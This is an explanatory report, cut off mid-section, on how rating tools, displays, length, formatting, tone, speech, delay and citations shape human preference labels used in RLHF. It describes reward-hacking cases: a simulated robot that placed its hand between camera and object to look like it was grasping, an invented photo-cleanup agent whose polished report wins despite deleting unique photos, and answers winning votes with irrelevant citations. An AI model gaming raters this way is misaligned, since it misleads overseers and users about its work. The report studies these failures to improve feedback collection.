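# What preference labels measure: how rater tools and displays shape human feedback for AI training

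## What is a preference label, and what does the rater see?

A preference label is a record that a person, the rater, judged one output of an AI model better than another. Developers collect thousands of these labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it suits tasks in which people can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule for it. In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

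ChatGPT made the method widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the other stages, the model learns to imitate example answers and is trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Human labels matter most where no program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can verify.

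The rater judges the output as it appears on a screen. The screen may show the output in a different form from the one the model produced, and may also leave out most of the work behind it. The rater usually sees the output before anyone has used it.

### From the model's work to a stored label

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to delete the duplicate photos in a folder on a laptop. The assistant can run commands on the laptop, and the developer has the model attempt the task twice. On attempt A, the model treats files with matching names as duplicates, deletes 212 of them, and ends with a message that has a bold heading and a few bullet points. On attempt B, it compares the contents of the files, deletes 190, and ends with two plain sentences. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of what the model did, including the commands and their results.

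The rating tool shows the rater only part of each trajectory. For example, it might show the request and the two closing messages side by side but leave the commands in the log, where the rater doesn't see them. The tool also renders the messages' formatting, which models write in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters to indicate layout. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *MDEval* that on a web page three hash signs become a heading and double asterisks become bold type. Commercial tools also render Markdown. According to *LLM human preference editor*, documentation from the data-labelling company Labelbox, customers upload conversations and outputs as structured text files, which the editor can display in a Markdown view.

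Our rater sees a neat report of 212 deletions beside a drab report of 190, and clicks "A slightly better". The pipeline determines what happens to that click. Christiano and colleagues stored the two segments with a distribution that put all the weight on the winner, or half on each for a tie. Wang and colleagues collect three to five judgments per comparison, average the three that agree most, round the result, and leave ties out of reward-model training. In the chat experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the tool recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and treated the rest as equal, so they might have discarded our rater's click.

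If the tool renders the formatting, the label still attaches to the stored text. The standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, takes in the prompt and the answer as tokens, which are short fragments of text. For attempt A, it receives asterisks and hyphens that the rater never saw, but not the type and spacing the rater saw. This need not do much harm if rendering is consistent, since a model can learn to associate asterisks with approval as easily as bold type.

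Rendering is not always reliable, though. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of Markdown errors in model output, ran 19,128 responses through a strict reference parser, three more lenient renderers and three programs that extract code. It counted a page as visibly corrupted when, for example, text meant as literal code leaked into the document or a code block wrongly included the prose after it. The errors it flags corrupted the displayed page in 94% of cases. Plain documents never broke, but among documents that passed the benchmark's own check, 41% of those with one code block nested inside another did. A rater who marks down a garbled page is judging the model's text and the renderer together, but the label does not record the renderer. Chen and colleagues gave their raters a button to switch between the raw source and the rendered page, which at least let them see the difference.

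### How labels train the model

Reward models mostly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the tidy report 1.2 and the drab one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the tidy report about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. The label is relative too. Lambert points out in the chapter *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

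Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the less expected choice, B, pushes the two scores almost three times as hard. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%. Random errors favor neither response, so they average out with enough data. If a display biases every rater in the same direction, the resulting errors don't average out, and the formula treats them as preferences.

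Once fitted, the reward model scores answers in place of the rater. The model being trained, called the policy, generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. The policy started as a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, and it received one score for each whole summary.

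A policy that chases the score alone may drift into text unlike anything the raters ever compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives that summary, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. With β at 0.05, a summary that is now a hundred times more likely than at the start loses about 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The larger policy ended at a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7.

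The method spread because of its results. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about five percentage points. Developers often repeat the cycle, because the policy changes during training and soon produces outputs that no rater has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, so what the labels contain still shapes the policy.

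### View, trajectory and outcome

A label might be about what the rater sees, the trajectory, or the outcome, meaning the output's effects in the world. For some tasks the distinction doesn't matter. Lambert uses the prompt "Write me a short poem about a goldfish", with the added requirement that each sentence start with the letter g. Everything that matters about the answer is on the screen, so a rater who likes the poem and checks the first letters has judged all three at once.

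In the photo task, attempt A looks better in the rater's view because it shows more duplicates removed and has a cleaner report. But a rater who read the commands would see that A matched files by name alone, and would probably choose B. The mistake becomes clear some weeks later, when the user looks for one of the 22 pictures A deleted that had no other copy. The rater's choice of A was reasonable given the two messages, but it becomes misleading when the training pipeline treats it as a comparison of the clean-ups themselves.

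Published work has examples of each gap. In the robot simulations of Christiano and colleagues, the built-in reward penalised large torques, the turning forces at the joints. These torques are the robot's actions, so they are part of the trajectory, but nobody can see them in a video. The researchers removed the penalty because they reasoned that it did not represent what a human viewer could prefer. This was sensible for their purpose, but it limits what we can conclude from the main result. With 700 labels, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, which no longer included the torque penalty.

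When an answer contains a dead link, a rater can see the whole trajectory without seeing the outcome. Bai and colleagues report that their raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. The full address was in the record and on the screen, so showing more of the text would not have helped. Someone had to click the link to find out that it was dead.

### The early rating tools

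Christiano and colleagues showed raters two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and offered four responses: left, right, tie, or "can't tell". Raters took three to five seconds on an average pair. They were instructed to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, raters first played the game themselves for five minutes, but they were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. One instruction made visibility a criterion, telling raters to prefer a clip that showed a pendulum still upright over one in which the pendulum had left the screen.

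On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. The reward model's input also differed from what the rater saw. In the robot tasks, it received the simulator's observations and the robot's actions as numbers, and in the Atari games it received stacks of four small images, each 84 by 84 pixels. This mismatch has therefore existed since the modern form of the method began.

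The best-known case of a display misleading raters comes from the same project. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object. Raters saw a flat picture and could not judge depth, so this looked to them like a successful grasp. Their labels matched what the picture showed, and training therefore rewarded the robot for appearing to grasp the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which changed what raters saw but not what they were asked to do. The post illustrates the failure with an animation and gives no figures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it did. The case also suggests that giving a reward model richer inputs may not make up for what raters cannot see. If the reward model for this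 task read simulator numbers, as in the project's other robot tasks, those numbers may well have included the true distance between hand and object, but the labels would not have trained the model to use it.

Stiennon and colleagues moved the comparison to text and paid far more attention to the rater. They built their own website, with a separate renderer for each kind of question. Raters first read the summaries without the Reddit post and wrote down what they took them to mean. They then saw the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The summaries came first because someone who already knows the post fills in what a vague summary omits and fails to notice the vagueness. In an earlier project at the same laboratory, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For the new project, the researchers trained raters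 to match the researchers' own judgments, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

On one subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). When the researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because one person had noticed something another had missed, although discussion itself also creates consensus.

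Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had raters compare replies during a conversation. The rater typed a message and picked one of two replies, which then became part of the dialogue. A typical conversation yielded about four labels. In the helpfulness task, raters chose the more helpful reply. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so their choice marked the worse reply and steered the dialogue further toward harm. The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred replies with dead links. The researchers selected raters for the quality of their writing, not for how well their labels agreed with anyone else's, and later found that raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

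Later tools give raters more information. Wang and colleagues let raters search the web, though not consult another language model, and show them up to 2,000 words of earlier conversation. The tool in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) displays the user's query and the candidate answers, along with retrieved reference notes and an analysis of what the user wanted. The stated aim is to base judgments on accurate information instead of intuition. The notes plausibly help with that. The analysis of intent is more awkward because the policy, the model being trained, writes it, so raters judge the model partly using information it supplied.

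Raters can label the same comparison differently even when the display hasn't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated the same comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same side 68% of the time. The figure is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons, but it suggests how much inconsistency an experiment on displays has to account for. Published agreement can also be higher than agreement in the raw judgments. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89, which they attribute partly to removing outlying judgments and comparisons with large disagreement.

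Lambert calls the design of interfaces for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science" and judges that the effect of subtle changes on how people interact with a model is not well studied. He gives the example that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. This is a practitioner's judgment and not a survey result, but the lack of public data makes it credible. As of 2026, he notes, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, so outsiders can seldom connect a label to the screen that produced it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to his text, lists the interface among the things that a reward model compresses into a single number, along with honesty, tone, length and the rater's own culture. Experiments on formatting support part of this concern about interfaces.

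### When is a gap an error?

Whether our photo rater made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted the label for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely say what they want labels for, and he distinguishes three roles raters can have. In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the evidence role, raters supply independent information, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers, and designers who ignore it are irrational. In the authority role, raters have a say because of who they are. A representative group of them acts as a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

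The roles call for different pipelines. Testing raters against the designers' own answers suits the extension role but undermines the authority role. High agreement among raters is a good sign if they are tracking a fact, but there is no reason to expect it if they represent a divided public. Coyne places the summary project of Stiennon and colleagues under extension, since they defined a good summary "according to our judgments", and the chat project of Bai and colleagues under evidence, since they let raters interpret helpfulness for themselves. On that reading, the 77% and 63% agreement figures are not directly comparable, because only the first project was trying to make raters agree with researchers.

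He also warns of confusion within a single task. When raters are told to reward answers that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", as OpenAI's were for its InstructGPT model, they have to guess whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. He proposes splitting the judgment into parts and collecting each differently: evidence about facts for whether a medication dose is right, extension for whether the tone should be excited or neutral, and authority for whether a model should take a stand on a political controversy.

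Coyne does not discuss displays, but his distinction can be applied to them, most clearly when labels serve as evidence about facts. If a developer uses the label to learn whether the clean-up worked, a display that hides the lost photos produces bad evidence, however carefully the rater looked. Evidence about a community's preferences is less simple. Showing people a phrase may be enough to learn whether they find it offensive, because the phrase is nearly all they have to judge. But showing them a piece of advice is not enough to learn whether they would want it once they knew where it led.

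Under extension, whether a label is correct depends on what the designers want. The label preferring attempt A is correct if the designer wants reports that look tidy, but wrong if the designer wants the photos kept safe, because that designer would have chosen B after reading the log. Coyne allows for such cases, in which the designers' preference is meant to track an outside standard, and says that raters should then be selected for their ability to track it. By the same reasoning, the tool should show raters what they need to do so.

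The gap is hardest to call an error when the label is an exercise of authority, like a vote. A vote that turns out badly is still valid, so a bad outcome alone cannot overturn the label. But the procedure can be faulty, as when a legislature votes on a bill after reading a misleading summary of it. The complaint is then that the raters never had a fair chance to decide the question put to them, and it would hold even if the photos had survived.

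## Does the way an answer is presented change which answer wins?

Presentation and content usually vary together. For example, one model writes long answers with headings, another writes short, plain ones, and the two also differ in what they get right. To isolate the effect of presentation, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and change only how they are presented. Such experiments are rare, and most of the evidence comes from websites where the public votes on competing answers. Analysts then try to separate the effects of presentation from those of content.

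### The same words, read or heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested whether people's preferences between written answers still hold when the answers are spoken. Developers of voice systems often assume they do, and convert the written answers to audio while keeping the original labels. The researchers took 100 exchanges, each with two competing answers, from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and 21 language models. A text-to-speech program read all 200 answers aloud in one neutral voice, and the researchers checked the clips by ear and replaced faulty ones. For a quarter of the exchanges, they chose answers that differed in length by at least 449 characters.

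They recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to read or listen to the answers. Twelve failed an attention check, which left 94. Each participant judged about 20 exchanges. They saw the earlier conversation as text, received the two answers one after the other, and rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. Then they picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end before they could replay it. Each answer received about nine ratings as text and nine as speech.

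The researchers counted the answer with the higher average rating as the winner. The same answer won with both readers and listeners in 53 out of 100 exchanges, close to the 50 expected if the two groups' ratings were unrelated.

The most extreme disagreements between readers and listeners suggest how this could happen. One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish. Answer A gave three facts and answer B gave one. Readers preferred A, by 82 points to 48, and one objected that B "only gave one". Listeners preferred B, by 91 to 58, and one complained that A "went off course". In another pair, one answer recommended something to watch and then invented a continuation of the conversation. Readers, who could skip the extra text, rated the two answers about equally. Listeners, who had to hear it, gave that answer 34 and the other 75. In a third pair, listeners favored a lively wrestling story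 that broke off partway through, while readers marked it down. The researchers picked these cases because they were extreme, so the cases show possible mechanisms but not how often each one operates.

Both readers and listeners gave longer answers higher ratings, but the same increase in length went with 4.9 extra points from readers and 3.5 from listeners. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and may depend on the voice, so it is too early to conclude that speech reliably reduces the preference for length. In a follow-up on 30 of the exchanges, the estimated length effect was 5.3 points for text, 1.8 for a male voice and 6.7 for a livelier voice.

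The second answer also did better, by an estimated 2.6 points, with no detectable difference between reading and listening. The advantage seems to come from receiving answers one at a time, whatever the medium. Tools that show both answers side by side avoid this effect, though raters can then favor one side of the screen. Listeners also rated each clip's sound quality on a separate slider. When they rated the sound one standard deviation better, they rated the content almost 8 points higher.

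When they declared a winner, readers also rated the two answers further apart than listeners did, by an average of 42 points compared with 28. A pipeline that turns ratings into labels using a fixed cutoff based on text ratings would therefore record many real audio preferences as ties.

### Could the disagreement be noise?

Two panels can pick different winners simply because each is small and people are inconsistent. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. For a single rater, it was poor, at 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, which the researchers call near good and good.

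Despite these figures, noise could still explain why readers and listeners agreed on only 53 of 100 winners. The intraclass correlation covers ratings of all 200 answers, so it is high if some exchanges have two good answers and others have two bad ones. Choosing a winner depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and that gap can be small even when the ratings as a whole are reliable. A standard calculation based on the intraclass correlation predicts agreement on about 78 winners if the panels shared the same underlying preferences, but this can be an overestimate because the correlation doesn't measure how reliably each panel picks winners.

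The paper's appendix has a more direct check. For 30 of the exchanges, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split the readers at random into two halves and compared which answers won. The halves agreed only 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners agreed 56% of the time. A later group of listeners rated the same exchanges after also hearing the earlier conversation read aloud. This group agreed with the readers 60% of the time but with the original listeners only 50% of the time, although both groups of listeners had heard the same recordings of the answers. The later group is a weak basis for comparison because nearly half of its members barely varied their ratings, but these figures give no sign that readers and listeners disagree more than listeners do among themselves. Half-panels are also noisier than full ones. After adjusting for panel size, two full panels with identical preferences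 would be expected to agree roughly 59% of the time, and a result of 53 out of 100 could easily occur by chance at that rate.

Agreement between readers and listeners rose when the researchers kept only the exchanges in which both panels had a clear favorite. Stricter thresholds raised agreement further but left fewer exchanges. Noise would produce this pattern, because exchanges with tiny gaps are close to coin flips. The result also shows that strong preferences mostly stay the same when text is changed to speech, despite striking exceptions like the exchange about fish.

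A test that uses every individual rating, not only the winners, gives better evidence for a real effect. For each trial, the researchers subtracted one answer's rating from the other's and fitted a model with separate terms for prompts, participants and random error. On average, listening did not push preferences toward one side. But the model fitted much better when the effect of listening could vary by prompt (p < 0.001), and the estimated effect had a standard deviation of 13 points across prompts. Inconsistent raters add to the random error, so they should not produce this result.

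The winner changed between text and audio 68% of the time for the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% for prompts that stood alone. The researchers suggest that listeners and readers may weigh continuity with the conversation differently. Another possibility is that the answers to follow-up questions were closer in quality, so the winner changed more easily.

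The experiment is good evidence that the medium changes preferences on particular prompts, but its headline figure is weak evidence that nearly half of all text labels would be wrong for speech. The experiment also shows that a single judgment is unreliable when two answers are close. By the paper's estimate, moderate reliability requires three or four raters per answer.

### Adjusting votes for style

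On public voting sites, the competing answers differ in wording as well as presentation, so analysts use regression to separate the two effects. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Most reward models use the same formula, but Arena uses it to score each language model rather than each answer.

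In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why some small models ranked above larger ones that people thought were better. They added terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, such as length, and each γ is a weight that the regression learns from the votes. The first version had four style features: the number of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, defined each difference as a proportion:

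z = (x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B)

For length, x is the number of tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison relative, so a 20-token gap gives a negligible z = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but z = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Suppose a verbose model beats a terse one in 60% of votes, and the verbose model's answers have 600 tokens while the terse one's have 200. Without style terms, the verbose model's lead in strength is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Now suppose the regression gives length a weight of 1. The length difference is (600 − 200) / 800 = 0.5, so length contributes 0.5, which is more than the whole lead. After adjusting for length, the verbose model's strength is 0.09 below the terse one's, and the formula predicts that it would win only about 48% of votes if the answers were equally long.

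The 60% figure alone could not show this. The regression estimates the weight on length from how results change as the length gap between the same two models' answers varies. If the more verbose model wins more often when its answer is much longer than when the lengths are close, the weight goes up.

The adjustment changed the real rankings too. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect, and Li and colleagues describe the effects of Markdown as second-order.

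Arena still uses this approach in 2026. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry rating system extended with features for style control, as does LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post announcing the release of the ranking code. The site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adds that the regression reweights votes so that models that appear more often do not distort the scores.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in March 2026 to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena's formula now includes a term to correct for each of these preferences. The changelog also records that in August 2025 the site went back to the plain formula, without style correction, as the default for its search leaderboard,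 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

### Length, formatting and tone

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares win rates by answer length. Scale runs a chat application in which people can use whichever model they like, and it occasionally offers them a comparison between that model and a rival. The two models' answers to the same message appear side by side, both unnamed, and the user chooses left, right, both good or both bad. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The remaining cases include ties as well as losses.

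A gap of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, so these are extreme cases. The rates are also not adjusted for which models wrote the long answers, so if stronger models also write more, some of the 67% reflects their strength. Scale's regression includes the models' strengths along with the style terms, and preference still rises with length. Once the regression took length into account, two Google models that tended to write long answers fell in the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

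The application renders Markdown, but two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently return Markdown through the API. Scale showed their answers unmodified, and both models tended to rank lower. When Scale controlled for Markdown, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth, which is consistent with plain display having lowered its rank. When Scale also controlled for length and loading time, o3 returned to ninth. Controlling for Markdown improved o4-mini's score, but it stayed in twelfth place.

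*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reports weights from a regression on Arena's data that also covered emoji and tone. Length had a weight of 0.238, against 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Emoji had almost no effect, at −0.004. For two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage on the regression's length feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in headers raises it to 50.7%.

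The researchers had a Gemini model sort each set of replies by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The weights were 0.029 for very positive tone, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. In raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The researchers think this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where harshness is part of the task. A regression that includes tone but not the request can't distinguish insults the user asked for from unwanted ones.

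The tone weights also depend on what else is in the regression. When the researchers took out length and formatting and kept only emoji and tone, the weight for very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, and the penalty for neutral tone almost doubled. Cheerful answers presumably also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted, so the tone weights included some of the effect of those features. Any other feature that the analysts did not measure could affect the weights in the same way.

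### Waiting for the answer

Both answers appear on the screen as the models generate them, and in Scale AI's regression, users tended to prefer the one that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought, rather than liking the wait itself. Lambert's remark about reasoning models that reply too fast is consistent with this explanation. Scale also says that a factor missing from the regression could explain the pattern.

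Other results in the same report suggest that any benefit from waiting is modest. Scale offered several Claude models in two versions, with and without extended thinking. The thinking versions were generally slower, so they should have had an advantage if a wait won votes by itself. In the ranking without style controls, none of them placed above its faster counterpart. The two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied, as did the two versions of Claude Opus 4, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4 placed two below the other. This isn't a clean test, because thinking can change the answer as well as the delay. Yet controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh.

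If the effect is real, it is a problem for training because the delay isn't recorded in the text that a reward model receives. Training on the extra votes would therefore teach the model to reward a feature of the answer that tends to accompany slow answers, such as length.

### Do more citations win?

Answers that draw on web search also show citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such answers over seven weeks, through a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena site. Answers came with links in the text and an expandable list of references. Answers with more citations tended to win: the number of citations had a weight of 0.209 when added to the Bradley-Terry formula. Length had a weight of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 on simple factual questions, which suggests that voters want less text when they need only one fact.

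The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims next to them. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and classify each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that voters do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may respond to the mere presence of links.

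The weights of 0.29 and 0.27 are nearly equal, which is the most worrying result in this group of studies, but it also has a less worrying explanation. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind. If voters like the extra claims, both weights will be positive even if everyone ignores the links. The category of irrelevant citations is also broad. The researchers found that it included pages on related topics and claims that went slightly beyond their source, as well as connections the model had made up. Still, irrelevant citations carried no visible penalty in the votes.

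*Search Arena* also reports a small experiment on citation style. Each company formats its citations differently, which could reveal which model wrote an answer, so the site randomly showed answers in either the company's own style or a standard one. The style made no significant difference to votes or rankings. Because the styles were assigned at random, the objections to the regressions don't apply to this result. However, the experiment tested only how the citations looked, not how many there were.

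Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied two collections of comparisons between answers to scientific questions: SciArena, with judgments from 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with judgments from 31 PhD annotators. In both, the raters had access to the cited sources. The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which it measured as entropy:

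diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one source four times has a diversity of 0, although the number of citations is the same.

Raters favored answers with fewer but more diverse citations. In the table, the SciArena and ResearchQA figures give the percentage-point change in the chance of winning when the difference between two answers grows by one standard deviation. The *Search Arena* figures are regression weights, so only their direction can be compared with the others.

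| | *Search Arena* | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | about 12,000 | 12,249 | 169 |
| Raters | visitors who wrote the prompts | researchers | PhD annotators |
| More citations | 0.209 | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More diverse citations | no separate estimate | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Longer answer | 0.334 | no significant effect | +21.4 points |

The studies may conflict partly because of what they counted. Citing a new source raises both an answer's citation count and its diversity, while citing the same source again raises the count but lowers diversity or leaves it low. *Search Arena* had no separate term for diversity, so its positive weight on citation count may reflect a liking for more sources, while Hou and colleagues' negative weight may reflect a dislike of repeated links to the same few. This explanation fits ResearchQA well, because the gain from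 diversity there is larger than the loss from citation count. It fits SciArena less well, because the loss is larger.

The studies also controlled for different things. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the weights for length and citations in separate regressions, so long, thorough answers with many links could have raised both. In their data, when Perplexity's Sonar Pro model drew on a larger set of search results, it cited more sources, wrote longer answers and won 64% of its comparisons, against 58% with the smaller set. Those figures don't separate the effects of citations, length and better research on the votes.

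Retrieval is probably another part of the explanation. In the scientific datasets, both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents, so extra citations didn't indicate a better search. On *Search Arena*, each system ran its own search, so a longer list of citations could mean that it had found more, and a voter who favors the longer list may be making a sensible guess. Differences between the raters may matter as well. Raters in both groups could open the cited sources, but a researcher judging an answer about the scientific literature has more reason to check a reference, and more skill in doing so, than a casual user asking about laptops.

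These explanations are compatible, and none of the studies tested them against each other. Such a test would have to add or remove citations in otherwise identical answers. Hou and colleagues did something close to this with four AI judges, language models that choose between answers much as human raters do. In each ResearchQA pair, they damaged one answer's reference list and left its text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the judges.

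A link to the wrong paper harms readers more than a wrong year does, but the judges could not open links, so the most harmful errors were the hardest to detect from the text. Human raters in ResearchQA did penalise visible mismatches between the citation numbers in the text and the reference list. An answer's chance of winning fell by 10 points for each standard deviation increase in these mismatches.

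### What the regressions cannot show

Suppose someone asks how to fix a squeaking bicycle brake. One model's answer covers only the pads. A second model's longer answer also covers the rim, and it wins because the rim was the problem. The regression includes data on length but not on whether an answer covered the rim, so enough votes like this increase the weight on length. Style control then subtracts credit that the second model earned by covering the rim. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

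The opposite mistake is just as possible, because any aspect of style that the analysts leave out still affects the model's score and looks like substance. Until 2025, Arena's style control had no term for tone. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. An adjusted score is therefore best read as the model's strength after allowing for a particular list of features, rather than as a measure of content quality alone.

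Formatting can help the reader even when it adds no information. Headings help people find the part they need, and a numbered list helps a cook keep their place in a recipe. People who preferred formatted answers to o3's plain ones in Scale's application may have found them easier to use. If so, their votes were correct for that application, but they might be wrong for a program that displays formatting as raw asterisks, or for a voice assistant, where headings have no obvious equivalent.

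Whether to adjust for style therefore depends on the purpose of the ranking or label. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may want the unadjusted ranking, because they will be reading the formatted answers. A developer who wants labels to show which answer is correct has more reason to adjust. But if correct answers also tend to be longer, adjusting for length will remove some of the information about correctness.

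The experiment with text and speech partly avoids this problem for length. Both groups judged the same words, so better content alone cannot explain why length helped more in text than in speech. If the difference is real, the medium must have played a part. It remains unclear whether readers overrated long answers, perhaps because they looked impressive, or listeners underrated them, perhaps because useful details went by too fast.

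Randomised trials would help more than further regressions. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run such trials for length and Markdown. Formatting is easier to test than length, because a site could show the same answer with headings to some voters and as plain paragraphs to others, whereas shortening an answer by much also changes what it says.

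## What happens when raters see only part of the work?

The rating tool in the photo example hid the model's commands, but raters can miss part of the work in other ways. A tool may cut off a long answer, drop the earlier turns of a conversation, or hide the sources a model read and the error messages its commands produced. The rater may have no way to run a program the model wrote, or may not read everything on the screen. The remedy depends on the cause, since a longer transcript helps when the tool has dropped something but not when the rater stops reading halfway.

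### Dropping the earlier conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested how much of a conversation crowdworkers need to see. The study used replies from 40 conversations in ReDial, a dataset in which one person recommends films to another. Some workers saw only the current turn, others also saw part of the earlier conversation, and others saw all of it. In one task, workers judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request. In another, they also saw the user's next message and rated the reply as very, somewhat or not useful. Three workers judged each reply in each condition.

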